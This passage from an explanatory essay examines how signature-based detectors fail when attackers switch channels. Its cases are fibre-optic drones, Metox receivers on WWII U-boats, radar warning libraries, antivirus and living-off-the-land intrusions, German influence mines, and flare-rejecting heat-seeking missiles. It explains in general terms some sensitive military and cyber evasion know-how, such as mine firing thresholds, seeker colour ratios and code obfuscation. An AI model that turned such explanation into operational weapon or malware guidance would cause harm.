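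The best evidence that the cable itself made a difference comes from January 2025, when Ukraine launched a new attack in the region. Ukrainska Pravda reports that, according to Russian Telegram accounts, Ukrainian jamming brought down every Russian drone except the fibre-optic ones. The claim compares the two kinds of drone at the same place and time, against the same jammers. The accounts were partisan and gave no numbers, but they had little reason to exaggerate how well Ukrainian jamming worked.

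It is much harder to say how far the fibre-optic cable decided the battle. Russia was also dropping guided bombs, sending in waves of infantry and using North Korean troops, as CEPA reported during the fighting. The 25 per cent figure covers vehicles destroyed by any means. A single supply road would have been vulnerable to any weapon that could reach it reliably. The cable probably hastened the crisis because the jammers protecting the trucks no longer helped, but the available figures do not separate its effect from that of other causes.

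These accounts also do not give the share of Russian drone attacks that used a cable. Sutea notes that a disproportionate number of Russian war bloggers' strike videos came from Kursk, but bloggers choose what to publish. He says the fibre drone has since become a staple weapon across the front. Ukraine copied it, and within months of mid-2025 its government had approved more than 80 Ukrainian designs.

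### What the cable costs

The spool of fibre-optic cable weighs several kilograms on the larger models, so the drone needs a bigger frame and stronger batteries. It flies more slowly and turns less sharply, which makes it easier to shoot down. The cable's weight also reduces the amount of explosive it can carry. CEPA reports that some models compensate with larger propellers and carry warheads similar to those of radio drones, but they cost more and take longer to prepare.

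The cable can snag on the ground or snap. *Hezbollah adopts new weapon*, an Associated Press report in Business Standard, adds that wind and other drones can tangle it. The cable can also lead the enemy to an operator who sends no radio signal. In one case, Ukrainian troops followed discarded fibres back to a Russian drone base and struck it.

Range was the most serious limit, but it has increased quickly. In January 2025 the smallest fibre drones could fly 2 km and the largest 20 km. Sutea gives more than 30 km for early 2026, and about 40 km for one Ukrainian model. The Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov, quoted by the Polish news site Forsal.pl, says Russia began fielding versions with a range of up to 50 km in late 2025. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) also gives 50 km for some recorded cases. These ranges require the longest cables, which add weight.

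Soldiers and manufacturers who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda in January 2025 expected radio to remain the main means of control. One platoon commander wanted a mix of radio drones on different frequencies, drones with machine vision and fibre drones, because each suited different tasks. Jammers are still worth having against an attacker who keeps all three, because if the defender turned them off, the crews could go back to lighter drones that need no spool.

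### Lebanon in 2026

Hezbollah began using fibre-optic drones soon after its fighting with Israel resumed in March 2026. They have been its main weapon against Israeli troops in southern Lebanon since a ceasefire in mid-April, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026). By mid-August Hezbollah had claimed more than 70 attacks with explosive drones since the beginning of March. *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat* (Diamond, 2026) reported that Hezbollah's drones had killed at least 12 Israeli soldiers by late June, a third of Israel's dead in Lebanon. Neither count separates fibre-optic drones from other types.

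Hezbollah switched to fibre-optic drones at little cost. Russia and Ukraine had already worked out the design and tactics, and an Israeli research centre that Crissy cites puts the price of each drone at only $300 to $400. The cable's short range hardly mattered, because Israeli troops were operating close by. *Hezbollah deploys a potent new weapon designed to evade Israeli detection* (Mallo, Shalev and Liebermann, 2026) quotes an Israeli military source who gives the cable's length as 15 km or more, which was enough to reach the troops in Lebanon and the towns along the border.

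An Israeli official told the Associated Press that Hezbollah seemed to have turned to small fibre-optic drones because Israeli air defences had been successful against its rockets, missiles and larger drones. If so, Hezbollah chose them to avoid interceptors as well as jamming. Ran Kochav, a former head of Israel's air defence command, said that Israel had spent years preparing for rockets and missiles and should have foreseen from the war in Ukraine that Iran's allies would adopt these drones.

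### Finding a drone that sends no signal

Fibre-optic drones evade many drone detectors as well as jammers, because those detectors pick up a radio link and a fibre drone has none. Britain began looking for alternatives in 2026. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN reports that UK Defence Innovation, a government body, gave companies until 21 April to propose ways to detect and destroy such drones, without committing itself to buy anything. UNIAN also reports that drone-detection radars don't work against these drones, but this is too sweeping. Radar detects the echo from the aircraft itself, however the operator controls it. Fibre drones are hard to detect by radar because they are small and fly low.

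Israel started with barriers and guns. The army put up hundreds of thousands of square metres of netting, added cages to vehicles and issued shotguns and fragmenting ammunition. Forsal.pl reports that the army also bought SMASH, a computerised gunsight that tracks a drone for the soldier aiming at it. Unlike nets, guns are useful only if soldiers have enough warning to fire them. The technology chief of Airwayz, a company that sells drone-tracking software, told Diamond that most soldiers hear a drone only three or four seconds before it arrives, and that 20 or 30 seconds would produce completely different results. His point about time is hard to dispute, even though he has a product to sell.

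Ukraine has tried to automate the shooting. Fedorov describes a gun turret that detects a drone, tracks it and calculates its path, so the operator only has to press a button to authorise fire. He says that more than ten units use it and that it can destroy fibre drones, but he gives no hit rate. Birds of Magyar, a Ukrainian drone unit, claims to detect fibre drones several kilometres away with mobile radar and to send up its own drones to ram or destroy them. However, the enemy can locate a radar because it transmits.

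Microphones avoid that problem. They pick up the noise of motors and propellers, which a drone makes even when it is controlled by cable, and they send out nothing that would reveal them to a drone crew. Zhang Xin (2026) distinguishes two designs in *Driven by battlefield demand, acoustic detection networks are "reborn"*, an article in the Chinese army's newspaper. In an array, several microphones stand close together, and sound reaches them at slightly different times. A computer aligns the recordings and adds them together, which strengthens the sound and gives its direction. A distributed network spreads thousands of cheap, simple sensors over a wide area.

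Ukraine's Sky Fortress is a distributed acoustic network that had about 14,000 sensors in 2025, at $400 to $1,000 each, compared with roughly $20,000 for even a small radar. Zhang cites a NATO assessment of one attack in which acoustic sensors tracked all 84 Russian drones that entered Ukrainian airspace and mobile gun teams shot down 80 of them. But they are not identified as fibre-optic drones, and an attack deep into Ukraine would normally use larger, louder aircraft. According to official Ukrainian accounts, acoustic networks helped track about 20 per cent of all targets that entered the country's airspace in 2025.

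A Sky Fortress sensor can detect some small drones only at 150 to 450 metres. A drone flying at an assumed 100 km/h covers that distance in 5 to 16 seconds. A sensor beside the troops would therefore give them more warning than their ears do, but less than the 20 seconds the Airwayz engineer wanted. Reaching 20 seconds would require placing sensors several hundred metres closer to the enemy and keeping them connected. Companies in Israel are working on systems that combine sound with radar, cameras and lasers.

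The Jerusalem Post's *Defense Ministry reports progress against Hezbollah drones* says that Israel has deployed some anti-drone systems. The army had tested over a hundred countermeasures by mid-August, when a Hezbollah drone seriously wounded an officer and two soldiers in southern Lebanon. Crissy reports that attacks had recently become less frequent, but this is weak evidence that the countermeasures were working, because Israel was also killing Hezbollah commanders whom it held responsible for drone launches.

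## Detectors that rely on a list of known signatures

A radio detector gives the same reading whether a fibre-optic drone is overhead or the sky is empty. People use detectors, unlike jammers, to judge whether a threat is near before they leave cover or bring a submarine to the surface. If the attacker moves to a channel the detector doesn't cover, the people relying on it get no warning and may assume they are safe.

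Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an enemy aircraft comes close to a submarine on 20 nights in 100, and the submarine's warning receiver detects the aircraft on 18 of those nights. Ignoring false alarms, the receiver is silent on 82 nights, and an aircraft is close on 2 of them, so the risk on a silent night is about 2.4 per cent. If the aircraft change to a frequency outside the receiver's range, it is silent on all 100 nights and the risk is 20 per cent. The crew can't tell from the receiver that anything has changed, so they will go on acting as if the risk were 2.4 per cent until something else, usually the attacks themselves, makes them doubt it.

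### Metox and metre-wave radar

In the Second World War, German submarines (U-boats) ran on diesel engines at the surface and on batteries below it, so they had to come up to recharge. Boats based in occupied France crossed the Bay of Biscay to reach the Atlantic, and British aircraft patrolled the bay from September 1941. By December the boats were surfacing only at night. McCue's *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* (1990), a quantitative study of the campaign, describes how the British responded by sending Wellington bombers to search at night from June 1942. The bombers used radar with a wavelength of about 1.5 metres, then switched on a searchlight for the last mile, where the radar could no longer pick up an echo.

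A submarine crew can in principle detect such a radar before the radar finds them. Over a distance *R* the pulse weakens as a jamming signal does, and the echo weakens by the same factor again on its way back:

signal at the submarine ∝ 1/R²

echo at the aircraft ∝ 1/R⁴

When the distance doubles, the submarine receives a quarter of the radar signal and the aircraft receives a sixteenth of the echo. The radar's designer has one advantage, knowing the exact frequency to listen for, but McCue judges that the warning receiver usually has the greater advantage.

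In the spring of 1942 the Germans recovered one of these radars from a crashed bomber. They hastily adapted a French receiver, called Metox after one of its makers, and began fitting it to U-boats that summer. Accounts differ on the shortest wavelength it covered. OP-20-G's *Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history that the US Navy's codebreaking section compiled from decrypted U-boat messages, gives 60 centimetres. Sternhell and Thorndike's *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* (1946), part of a US Navy study of the campaign, gives 130 centimetres.

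Metox, the U-boats' radar warning receiver, seemed to work. The share of U-boat crossings that Allied aircraft sighted fell sharply after the summer of 1942, although the aircraft flew about as much as before. But Sternhell and Thorndike found little sign of the same effect around Trinidad. Between August 1942 and January 1943, aircraft with radar effectively searched 241 square miles an hour there, and aircraft without it searched 127. If the boats had been detecting the radar and diving, the radar aircraft should have lost that advantage. They had lost it by December and January, but those two months produced only 14 contacts, too few to be conclusive.

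Sternhell and Thorndike lean towards a partly psychological explanation. The searchlight had frightened U-boat crews into surfacing by day, which was more dangerous, and they went back to surfacing at night because they trusted the Metox receiver. If this is right, the receiver reduced sightings without detecting many aircraft.

### A radar outside the band

In February and March 1943 the Allies introduced an airborne radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which also detected U-boats at longer range. By either account of its limits, the Metox receiver could not pick up this wavelength. The aircraft were still using radar, but they had in effect switched to a channel that Metox did not cover.

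On 30 May, the commander of the U-boat U-196 reported that aircraft had twice flown at him in the dark "without radar". He had inferred this from his receiver's silence, although it is hard to see how the aircraft could have found him at night without radar. Another commander, Hartenstein of U-156, had drawn the right conclusion on 7 March, within weeks of the new radar's introduction: "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless."

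His superiors spent the next six months pursuing other explanations, which OP-20-G could follow in the decrypts. They first supposed that the radar now produced tones too high to hear in the headphones, so they added a visual indicator to Metox. By chance, Allied naval aircraft in the Mediterranean were using metre-wavelength radar that did produce such tones. The indicator detected it, so for about two months German engineers believed they had solved the problem.

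Next the Germans suspected that the Allies were finding U-boats with infrared detectors, because some crews had seen a dull red glow on attacking aircraft. They coated the boats with paint meant to absorb infrared, but according to McCue the paint made them more visible to radar. The British learned of the theory and planted false evidence to support it.

Then the Germans blamed Metox itself. The receiver gave off radio waves, and tests showed that another receiver could detect them from 30 miles away. A British prisoner falsely claimed that Allied aircraft were homing in on these waves. The Allies had considered doing this but dropped the idea as impractical in an aircraft. U-boat Command banned Metox in August 1943.

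Its replacement, Wanz, gave off about one twenty-fifth as much radiation and could detect an aircraft at greater range, but it covered only wavelengths of 120 to 150 centimetres, which the most dangerous aircraft had stopped using. Many commanders would not use it anyway, because they had come to fear any radiation.

According to Sternhell and Thorndike, the German air force captured an intact 10-centimetre bombing radar at Rotterdam in March 1943, and scientists soon worked out its characteristics. Switching it on beside a Metox receiver would have shown that the Metox could not detect it. But U-boat Command did not accept until September that aircraft were using this wavelength against submarines, and Sternhell and Thorndike could not explain the delay.

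A bad test may have contributed. McCue says that in May the Germans tried an early version of Naxos, a receiver for the 10-centimetre band. It was so insensitive that it detected nothing, and they took this as evidence that no 10-centimetre radar was in use. Sternhell and Thorndike, however, date the first Naxos sets to the autumn. An insensitive detector on the right channel can mislead its users even more than one on the wrong channel, because finding nothing appears to rule out the true explanation.

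### The losses of May 1943

The Royal Navy (2021) puts U-boat losses at a dozen in March 1943 and 15 in April. In May they rose to 43 according to *Black May (World War II)*, an encyclopaedia article, or 41 according to a book listed by the Centre for Maritime Historical Studies at the University of Exeter. More U-boats at sea do not fully explain the rise. *Large Wolf Packs Battle North Atlantic Convoys*, another chapter of the US Navy study, says that over 100 boats were at sea in the Atlantic for most of the period from October 1942 to June 1943.

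It is tempting to attribute the jump to the new radar, but the encyclopaedia's breakdown of the 43 losses shows how much else was involved:

| Cause | U-boats lost |
|---|---|
| Aircraft from shore bases | 14 |
| Aircraft from ships | 2 |
| Ships and aircraft together | 5 |
| Ships alone | 12 |
| Bombing raids | 3 |
| Collision, submarine, missing and other | 7 |

Aircraft hunting at sea contributed to 21 of the losses, about half. Even these cannot all be attributed to 10-centimetre radar, because the table doesn't show which aircraft carried it, whether they found the boat by radar or by eye, or whether a working receiver would have let the boat escape. Ships carried such radar too, but it did not guarantee success. *Numbers are Essential*, a study of the spring of 1943, describes convoy ONS 154, whose escorts had just received centimetre radar and equipment for locating U-boats by their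 radio messages. Eighteen U-boats still sank fourteen of its ships. The study argues that the decisive change was the increase in escorts and very-long-range aircraft, along with the arrival of escort carriers, small aircraft carriers that sailed with or near the convoys.

Sternhell and Thorndike also name escort carriers as a major cause of the aircraft's success that summer, along with better weather and longer days. In May, carrier aircraft contributed to only three sinkings, so shore-based aircraft account for much more of that month's jump. Carriers may also have protected convoys by forcing boats to dive, which a count of sinkings would not show.

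The effect of codebreaking is the hardest to estimate. McCue suggests that decrypted messages, when available, doubled the rate at which aircraft could search the Bay of Biscay by halving the area they had to cover. He reached this figure by analogy with the benefit the Germans gained from reading Allied messages, not by measuring it. The official British history, which he cites, describes the contribution as hard to assess and mainly indirect.

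Codebreaking also leaves its victims nothing to detect. In May 1943, U-boat Command noted in its war diary, transcribed by the U-boat Archive, that the Allies had a good idea of how many boats were patrolling in one area. It concluded that the only explanation was that aircraft had located them. Whether or not aircraft were the true source in that case, U-boat Command was ruling out sources it had no way to detect.

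The new radar probably caused a substantial part of the losses, but its exact share can't be calculated from these figures. The commanders' messages record attacks without warning, which is evidence that Metox failed regardless of that share.

### How the Allies overrated Naxos

By October 1943 the Germans had a marginally effective Naxos radar detector, and better antennas improved it in early 1944. The Allies learned of it in December 1943. Some wrongly assumed that every U-boat could detect the 10-centimetre radar and escape, and several squadrons switched their radars off.

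Based on earlier months, Sternhell and Thorndike estimated that aircraft on night patrols over the bay should have made 149 contacts from October 1943 to January 1944. They sighted 46 U-boats, and another 65 radar contacts, probably U-boats, disappeared before the crew could see anything. The remaining 38 never appeared on radar. If Naxos caused the entire shortfall, it allowed 69 per cent of the boats to avoid being sighted. That is an upper limit, because U-boats were also spending less time on the surface. Even so, radar covered several times as much sea as the human eye, so the squadrons lost more contacts by switching it off than they lost to Naxos.

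In September 1941 RAF Coastal Command, which flew the patrols, ran a simple test of whether U-boats were detecting its radar. Aircraft off Brest switched their radars off in alternate weeks. They made 3 contacts in 528 hours without radar and 8 in 541 hours with it. The numbers are small, but if U-boats had receivers that warned them to dive when a radar approached, the aircraft should have made fewer contacts with radar than without it.

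Other Allied engineers tried to deceive the listener with a device called Vixen, which gradually reduced the radar's power as the aircraft closed in. It exploited the difference between the two formulas above. When an aircraft flies from 16 miles to 8, the signal at the submarine grows fourfold and the echo sixteenfold. If the radar's power drops to a fifth over the same distance, the submarine's operator hears the signal weaken slightly, as if the aircraft were leaving, while the echo still grows more than threefold. Vixen arrived too late and in too few aircraft for anyone to establish its value. It also needed a first contact at 15 miles or more, and fewer than half of contacts were made at that range.

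The Germans reacted much faster to the next change of wavelength. In January 1944 they recovered a 3-centimetre radar from a bomber shot down over Berlin, and this time they assumed that aircraft would soon use it against U-boats. They began installing an antenna for that wavelength in the spring, before the new radar had achieved much against submarines. Since Rotterdam, the connection between the people who examined captured equipment and the people who chose what to listen for had improved more than the electronics had.

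### Matching a pulse to a library

A modern radar warning receiver covers many frequency bands and is designed to identify the signals it picks up. *Countermeasures*, a naval textbook chapter, gives the required coverage as 30 kilohertz to 50 gigahertz. That range is too wide for a single circuit, so engineers connect several tuners to a common set of amplifiers. For each signal, the receiver measures the frequency, the length of each pulse, the number of pulses per second and the direction of arrival. It may also measure how often the radar's beam sweeps past. A computer compares these values with a library of known emitters and displays the nearest match.

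Here is an invented library with two entries:

| Emitter | Frequency (GHz) | Pulse length (microseconds) | Pulses per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-guidance radar | 9.0–9.4 | 0.5–1.0 | 1,500–2,500 |
| Ship's navigation radar | 9.3–9.5 | 0.05–1.0 | 500–2,000 |

A signal at 9.2 GHz with pulses of 0.8 microseconds, 2,000 times a second, fits only the first entry, and the pilot gets a missile warning. If the radar's crew raise the rate to 4,000 pulses a second, the signal fits neither entry and the display shows an unknown emitter. If they move to 9.35 GHz and 1,200 pulses a second, the signal fits only the second entry and the display shows the radar as a harmless ship.

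The pilot would be better off if the display showed an unknown emitter than if it showed a ship, since an unknown signal at least gives a reason for suspicion. Widening the library's first entry to between 1,000 and 4,000 pulses a second would catch both changes, but more real navigation radars would then set off missile warnings, and pilots who often manoeuvre for nothing learn to ignore the display. McCue describes the same choice on the U-boats. An aircrew lost little by investigating a false contact, because they had to fly all night anyway, while a U-boat that dived for nothing lost time it needed to charge its batteries. The U-boat's operator therefore had more reason to wait for a clear signal, and missed more aircraft.

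A radar warning receiver can't detect a heat-seeking missile, however good its library of known signals, because the missile steers by the target's heat and transmits nothing. The receiver may pick up a radar that the launch crew used to find the aircraft, but a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile can aim by eye. To detect the missile itself, the aircraft needs another kind of sensor, such as one that detects the rocket's exhaust.

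### Reprogramming and its limits

Somebody has to record an emitter before it can be added to a library. *Countermeasures* describes how ships, aircraft and ground units carry recorders and send the recordings to intelligence centres. Analysts extract the measurements, programmers write a new entry and check that it doesn't clash with existing ones, and the armed forces distribute the update. Until then, every aircraft relies on the old list. Wartime reserve modes lengthen the delay because nobody can record them before the enemy first uses them.

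A new library entry also doesn't help if the antenna or tuner can't receive the signal, so no update would have helped Metox. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How Electronic Countermeasures Went Wrong* (1989) reports a similar problem on the American B-1B bomber. Engineers designed its defensive system's basic receiver between 1974 and 1978. When they later added new techniques and a new computer, the old receiver's limits remained, and the Air Force general in charge of such programmes said that software could not fix them.

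The same article describes an attempt to anticipate signatures not yet on the list. In 1981 Richard DeLauer, the Pentagon's head of research, complained that the armed forces designed electronic warfare equipment only against weapons already deployed or nearly ready, so they were behind from the start. He told them to design for forecast threats as well. The forecasters expected Soviet radars to change from analogue to digital signal processing, as American ones had, and engineers developed jamming techniques on that assumption. Soviet designers mostly kept analogue processors, and the techniques failed against them. The new equipment was meant to be general, but it was still tuned to particular signatures, which now came from a forecast.

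### Systems that learn to handle unknown radars

"Cognitive" electronic warfare is meant to reduce this dependence on lists. A learned system tries to infer what a radar is doing from its signal, rather than look for a matching entry, then chooses a response and checks whether it works. The need is growing because engineers can now change a radar's waveform in software, and an adaptive radar can change its own from one transmission to the next.

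Military Embedded Systems' *Cognitive electronic warfare* (2017) reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave BAE Systems $13.3 million to continue work on helping aircraft counter unknown and adaptive radars. A technical director at the company said existing systems could do very little about a radar that was missing from their signature library or that they mistook for another. A Lockheed Martin director said the US Navy's newer shipboard system was designed to deal with adaptive radars.

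Both men work for companies that sell such systems, and neither gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for radars outside the library. DARPA considered the problem worth funding, but the contract is not evidence that BAE solved it. The Lockheed Martin director made the most informative remark, that testing was an even bigger challenge than development because it was hard to define how effective a response to an adaptive radar had to be.

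A useful test would leave some real radars out of the system's training and library, then count how often it recognised them as threats and how often it raised the alarm over harmless signals. Even a good result would apply only to signals that the antenna and tuners could receive. A system that learns may not need the list, but it would still miss a heat-seeking missile, because the missile transmits no signal for it to receive.

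### Malware

Antivirus software began by checking files against a list of known signatures. Analysts obtain a malicious program, extract something that identifies it and send this signature to every customer. The simplest signature is a hash, a short number computed from the whole file. If a scanner finds a file with the same hash, it has almost certainly found the same program, so false alarms are rare. But changing a single byte changes the hash, so analysts also look for sequences of instructions that survive small edits. These catch more variants but occasionally match harmless software.

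Attackers responded by changing the code without changing what it does. They can encrypt or compress the program so that its recognisable parts appear only when it runs, or have software generate a different version for each victim. The scanner still reads the file, but nothing in it matches the list, as when a radar changes its pulse rate. Attackers can often buy the scanner and test new code against it before using it, which a radar crew usually can't do with an enemy's receiver.

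Some attackers don't bring a malicious program. With a stolen password, an attacker can log in and use the tools that administrators use to run commands, copy files and manage other computers, a technique known as "living off the land". The scanner finds only legitimate programs, often signed by the maker of the operating system, and correctly reports no malware. Because the attacker has switched channels completely, a longer list of malicious files doesn't help, and adding the administrators' tools to the list would stop administrators from working.

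Defenders can instead monitor behaviour, such as an accounts clerk's computer suddenly running commands on fifty others. This can catch attackers who alter their code or use legitimate tools, but administrators sometimes do similar things, so false alarms become the main problem. Suppose a company's computers record 10 million events a day, of which 10 belong to an attack. A detector that catches all 10 and wrongly flags only one harmless event in 10,000 produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so about 1 alert in 100 is real. If analysts can examine only 100 alerts a day and can't tell which are more suspicious, they will find on average one of the 10 attack events. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the detector miss some of the attacker's actions.

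## Sea mines and heat-seeking missiles: sensors that measure something else

German sea mine designers changed channel several times between 1939 and 1945 by fitting a new sensor to much the same weapon. Missile designers have done this since the Vietnam War, usually after defenders learned to hide or imitate what the previous sensor measured.

### The magnetic mine

In 1939 most mines were contact mines, which floated below the surface on a mooring cable and exploded when a ship struck them. Minesweepers cleared them by towing a wire that cut the cable. A magnetic mine lies on the seabed, so it has no cable to cut. It explodes when a ship passing overhead changes the local magnetic field by more than a set amount. Steel ships change the field because the Earth's field magnetises them, and some of this magnetism becomes permanent during construction.

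Britain had tested magnetic mines in 1918 but was poorly prepared for German ones. Stanley's *Minesweeping in the Second World War* (2020) describes how the steamer Marwari was mined off Swansea on 3 October 1939, in a channel that minesweepers had cleared many times. Stanley, a retired Royal Navy commodore, adds that Britain was losing four or five merchant ships a day that autumn. That rate can only apply to the worst days, since he puts the total lost by the end of April 1940 at 133.

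In November a German aircraft dropped a magnetic mine on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames Estuary, where the falling tide uncovered it. The Australian War Memorial dates the drop to the evening of 23 November, but Cap d'Antifer's naval history page *Fighting the Secret Weapons* and the August 1940 magazine article *"De-gaussing" Ships in New Zealand* give 22 November. John Ouvry and a team from HMS Vernon, the navy's mine school, disarmed the mine at low tide. The physicist Albert Wood took apart its firing mechanism, and the navy learned what change in the magnetic field would fire it.

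### Hiding a magnetic field, or imitating one

Degaussing hides a ship from magnetic mines by passing a current through electric cable around the hull, which produces a magnetic field opposing the ship's own. The Engineer's *November 1945* quotes a contemporary article saying that this gave ships "a high degree of immunity". The article's author said he had helped develop Britain's own magnetic mine, so he was not a neutral judge.

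In an invented example, a ship changes the magnetic field at the seabed by 50 units, and a mine fires when the change reaches 20. Coils that cancel 90 per cent of the ship's field reduce the change to 5 units, so the ship passes safely. If the mine's designers lower the threshold to 4, the ship sets it off despite the coils. Stanley reports that Germany introduced more sensitive settings in 1941. This was a stronger attack on the same channel, and better coils could in principle counter it.

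Magnetic minesweeping imitates a ship's magnetic field. The British developed the LL sweep, a pair of buoyant electric cables that a degaussed minesweeper towed. Current passing between the cables through the seawater produced a field that set off the mines at a distance. In March 1940 the navy decided to fit the sweep to every minesweeper that could tow it.

Germany's first replies were magnetic too. From May 1940 some mines responded to a field of the opposite polarity, so minesweepers had to cover the same water twice. Others had counters that let between one and sixteen ships pass before the mine exploded, according to *Damn the Torpedoes* (1991), an official U.S. Navy history of mine countermeasures. A channel could therefore seem clear after several sweeps and still be dangerous.

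### Sound

An acoustic mine has a microphone and explodes when it detects the noise of a ship's engines and propellers. Degaussing does not protect against it, because running current through a coil changes the magnetic field around the hull but not the noise.

Germany introduced these mines in late 1939, according to the U.S. Navy's history, or in October 1940 in the Thames Estuary, according to Stanley. Stanley's date is more convincing because he describes what made the Royal Navy suspicious. German aircraft were switching off their engines as they laid the mines, and the victims were the faster ships. The Royal Navy inferred a new channel from the pattern of attacks more quickly than U-boat Command did in 1943.

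The navy advised ships in water shallower than 20 fathoms (37 metres) to stay below 9 knots, which made them quieter but easier for aircraft and submarines to attack. In late October it recovered an acoustic mine near Porthcawl in Wales, and by the end of the year it was widely fitting minesweepers with a vibrating hammer that set off such mines by imitating a ship's noise. While sweeping in December, the trawler Courtier set off four acoustic mines in quick succession, and the last explosion broke the legs of four of her crew.

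Ships had no acoustic counterpart to degaussing. The U.S. Navy notes that nobody could easily muffle the complex noise of a ship under way, so defenders had to rely on imitating that noise and sailing slowly.

### Mines that require two signals

Germany then combined the two sensors in one mine. What this does to a defence depends on how the designer connects them:

| The mine fires on | To hide a ship, the defender must suppress | To sweep the mine, the defender must imitate |
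|---|---|---|
| Either signal | Both | Either one |
| Both signals together | Either one | Both at once |

The German mines needed a magnetic and an acoustic signal together to detonate. A minesweeper towing only the magnetic cables, or only a hammer, could pass over one without setting it off, so crews had to use both at the same time.

These mines could not fire without a magnetic signal, so degaussing should still have protected ships. But Stanley says the mines endangered ships whose degaussing was working, probably because coils never cancel a field completely. With sound as a second check, designers could make the magnetic sensor respond to the weak field that remained, without stray magnetic disturbances setting off the mine.

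### Water pressure

As a ship moves, water flows back around and under its hull. The flow is faster than in the undisturbed sea, and faster flow means lower pressure, so the pressure on the seabed drops while the ship passes. The German pressure mine, which the Allies called the Oyster, fired when the pressure fell by at least two inches of water for at least seven seconds. The U.S. Navy gives this as the average effect of a 120-foot ship at ten knots. The time is easy to check, because ten knots is 16.9 feet per second:

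120 / 16.9 ≈ 7.1 seconds.

The pressure drop grows roughly with the square of the speed. At four knots the same ship takes 18 seconds to pass, which is long enough, but the drop is only

2 × (4 / 10)² ≈ 0.3 inches,

which is far too small to fire the mine. The British did in fact believe that ships could pass safely at four knots, and they later worked out safe speeds for different types of ship.

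A degaussed, silent ship still displaces the same amount of water, so neither of the earlier protections helped against pressure mines. Imitating a ship to clear the mines was also difficult. A small device can make more noise than a ship, and a cable can produce a stronger magnetic field, but a comparable pressure drop needs something about as large as a ship moving at a ship's speed, and whatever tows it can set off the mine too.

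Scientists at an American test station built a large towed barge in sixteen days, but it could not protect the ship towing it. Others tried a huge nylon sleeve called the Loch Ness Monster, which proved unmanageable. Some destroyer captains planned to steam towards a minefield and turn away sharply so that their wash would fire the mines, but this was usually too hazardous. The only practical method was to send an expendable ship, packed with buoyant material, over the mines. Minesweepers also took advantage of summer storms to clear mines that needed both a pressure change and noise to fire. The swell produced the pressure change, and the minesweepers supplied the noise. The Germans responded by making the pressure sensors less sensitive.

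Germany had held these mines in reserve for most of the war, fearing that the Allies would copy them and use them against German ships. Early in 1944 Hitler ordered 4,000 laid around Normandy, Le Havre and Cherbourg, but most were still in reserve when the Allies landed on 6 June, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Operation Neptune*. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates their first use to that night, while Captain Chris O'Flaherty, in extracts published with Stanley's history, gives 11 June. The Allies recovered two on 22 June, so Germany had at most 16 days to use the mines before the Allies could examine one. O'Flaherty thinks Germany laid too few of them and laid them too slowly.

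Stanley says that the mines' presence, "real or assumed", also significantly slowed the build-up of Allied forces ashore. At Cherbourg, where the Germans had laid a mix of contact, magnetic and pressure mines, minesweepers made eight sweeps a day for 85 days. The U.S. Navy's history concludes that the only true counter to such a mix was minehunting, which means finding each mine and identifying its type instead of trying to trigger it.

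German mines sank about 534 merchant ships in the Second World War, totalling 1,406,037 gross tons, but Britain's ports stayed open throughout. NavWeaps does not divide the losses by type of mine, so the total does not show what each change of sensor achieved. According to the site, losses peaked in 1939 and 1940, before the British could counter the magnetic mine, which suggests that the first change of sensor did the most damage. But the number of mines changed too, because German aircraft flew fewer minelaying missions after the invasion of Russia in June 1941.

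### How a spinning disc finds a heat source

An early heat-seeking missile, such as the American Sidewinder of the 1950s, has a small telescope in its nose that focuses heat onto a single detector. A patterned disc called a *reticle* sits in front of the detector. In a common design, the disc spins. One half has alternating clear and opaque spokes, and the other half lets through 50 per cent of the heat everywhere.

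The hot part of an aircraft forms a small image on the disc. As the spokes cross the image, the detector produces a burst of pulses, then a steady signal during the other half of the turn. The timing of the burst within each turn shows the target's direction, and the missile steers that way. A sunlit cloud covers several spokes at once and produces an almost steady signal, which the electronics filter out.

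The detector measures only how much heat gets through the disc from moment to moment, so it can't distinguish an engine from any other small, hot object. A flare, typically a block of magnesium, Teflon and a synthetic rubber called Viton, is small and much hotter than an engine. When both are in view, their pulses add together and the stronger source dominates the combined signal.

The spinning disc makes this worse for the missile. When the missile points straight at the aircraft, the aircraft's image falls on the centre of the disc, where the spokes are so narrow that the image covers several at once and the pulses fade. As a flare drops away from the centre, its signal grows while the aircraft's is almost gone. Once the missile turns to follow the flare, the aircraft soon leaves its field of view.

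### Telling a flare from an engine by colour

A flare is brighter than an engine, but the balance between its wavelengths is different. For an ideal emitter, Planck's law gives the radiance (the power emitted per unit of area, solid angle and wavelength) at wavelength λ and temperature T:

L = (2hc² / λ⁵) × 1 / (e^(hc/λkT) − 1)

Here h is Planck's constant, c the speed of light and k Boltzmann's constant. A two-colour seeker measures the heat in two bands and compares them. With wavelengths of 2.5 and 4.5 micrometres, and T in kelvins, the ratio is

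L(2.5) / L(4.5) = (4.5 / 2.5)⁵ × (e^(14,388/4.5T) − 1) / (e^(14,388/2.5T) − 1).

The first factor is 18.9. For hot engine parts at 900 K the ratio comes to 18.9 × 33.9 / 597.7, or about 1.1. For a flare at 2,200 K it is 18.9 × 3.28 / 12.68, or about 4.9. The table compares equal areas of each, taking the engine's radiance at 4.5 micrometres as 1:

| | At 2.5 micrometres | At 4.5 micrometres | Ratio |
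|---|---|---|---|
| Engine, 900 K | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Flare, 2,200 K | 50 | 10 | 4.9 |

A seeker that uses only the shorter wavelength receives 47 times as much radiation from the flare as from the same area of engine, so it follows the flare. A two-colour seeker can reject any source whose ratio of shorter-wavelength to longer-wavelength signal is above, say, 2.4, which for ideal emitters means anything hotter than about 1,300 K. A bigger flare of the same kind does not help the aircraft, because doubling the flare's area doubles the signal in both bands and leaves the ratio unchanged.

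Real engines and flares are not ideal emitters. The carbon dioxide in jet exhaust radiates strongly between 4 and 5 micrometres, and the air absorbs part of that radiation before it reaches the missile. The principle is the same, but designers have to measure real aircraft and flares to set the limit.

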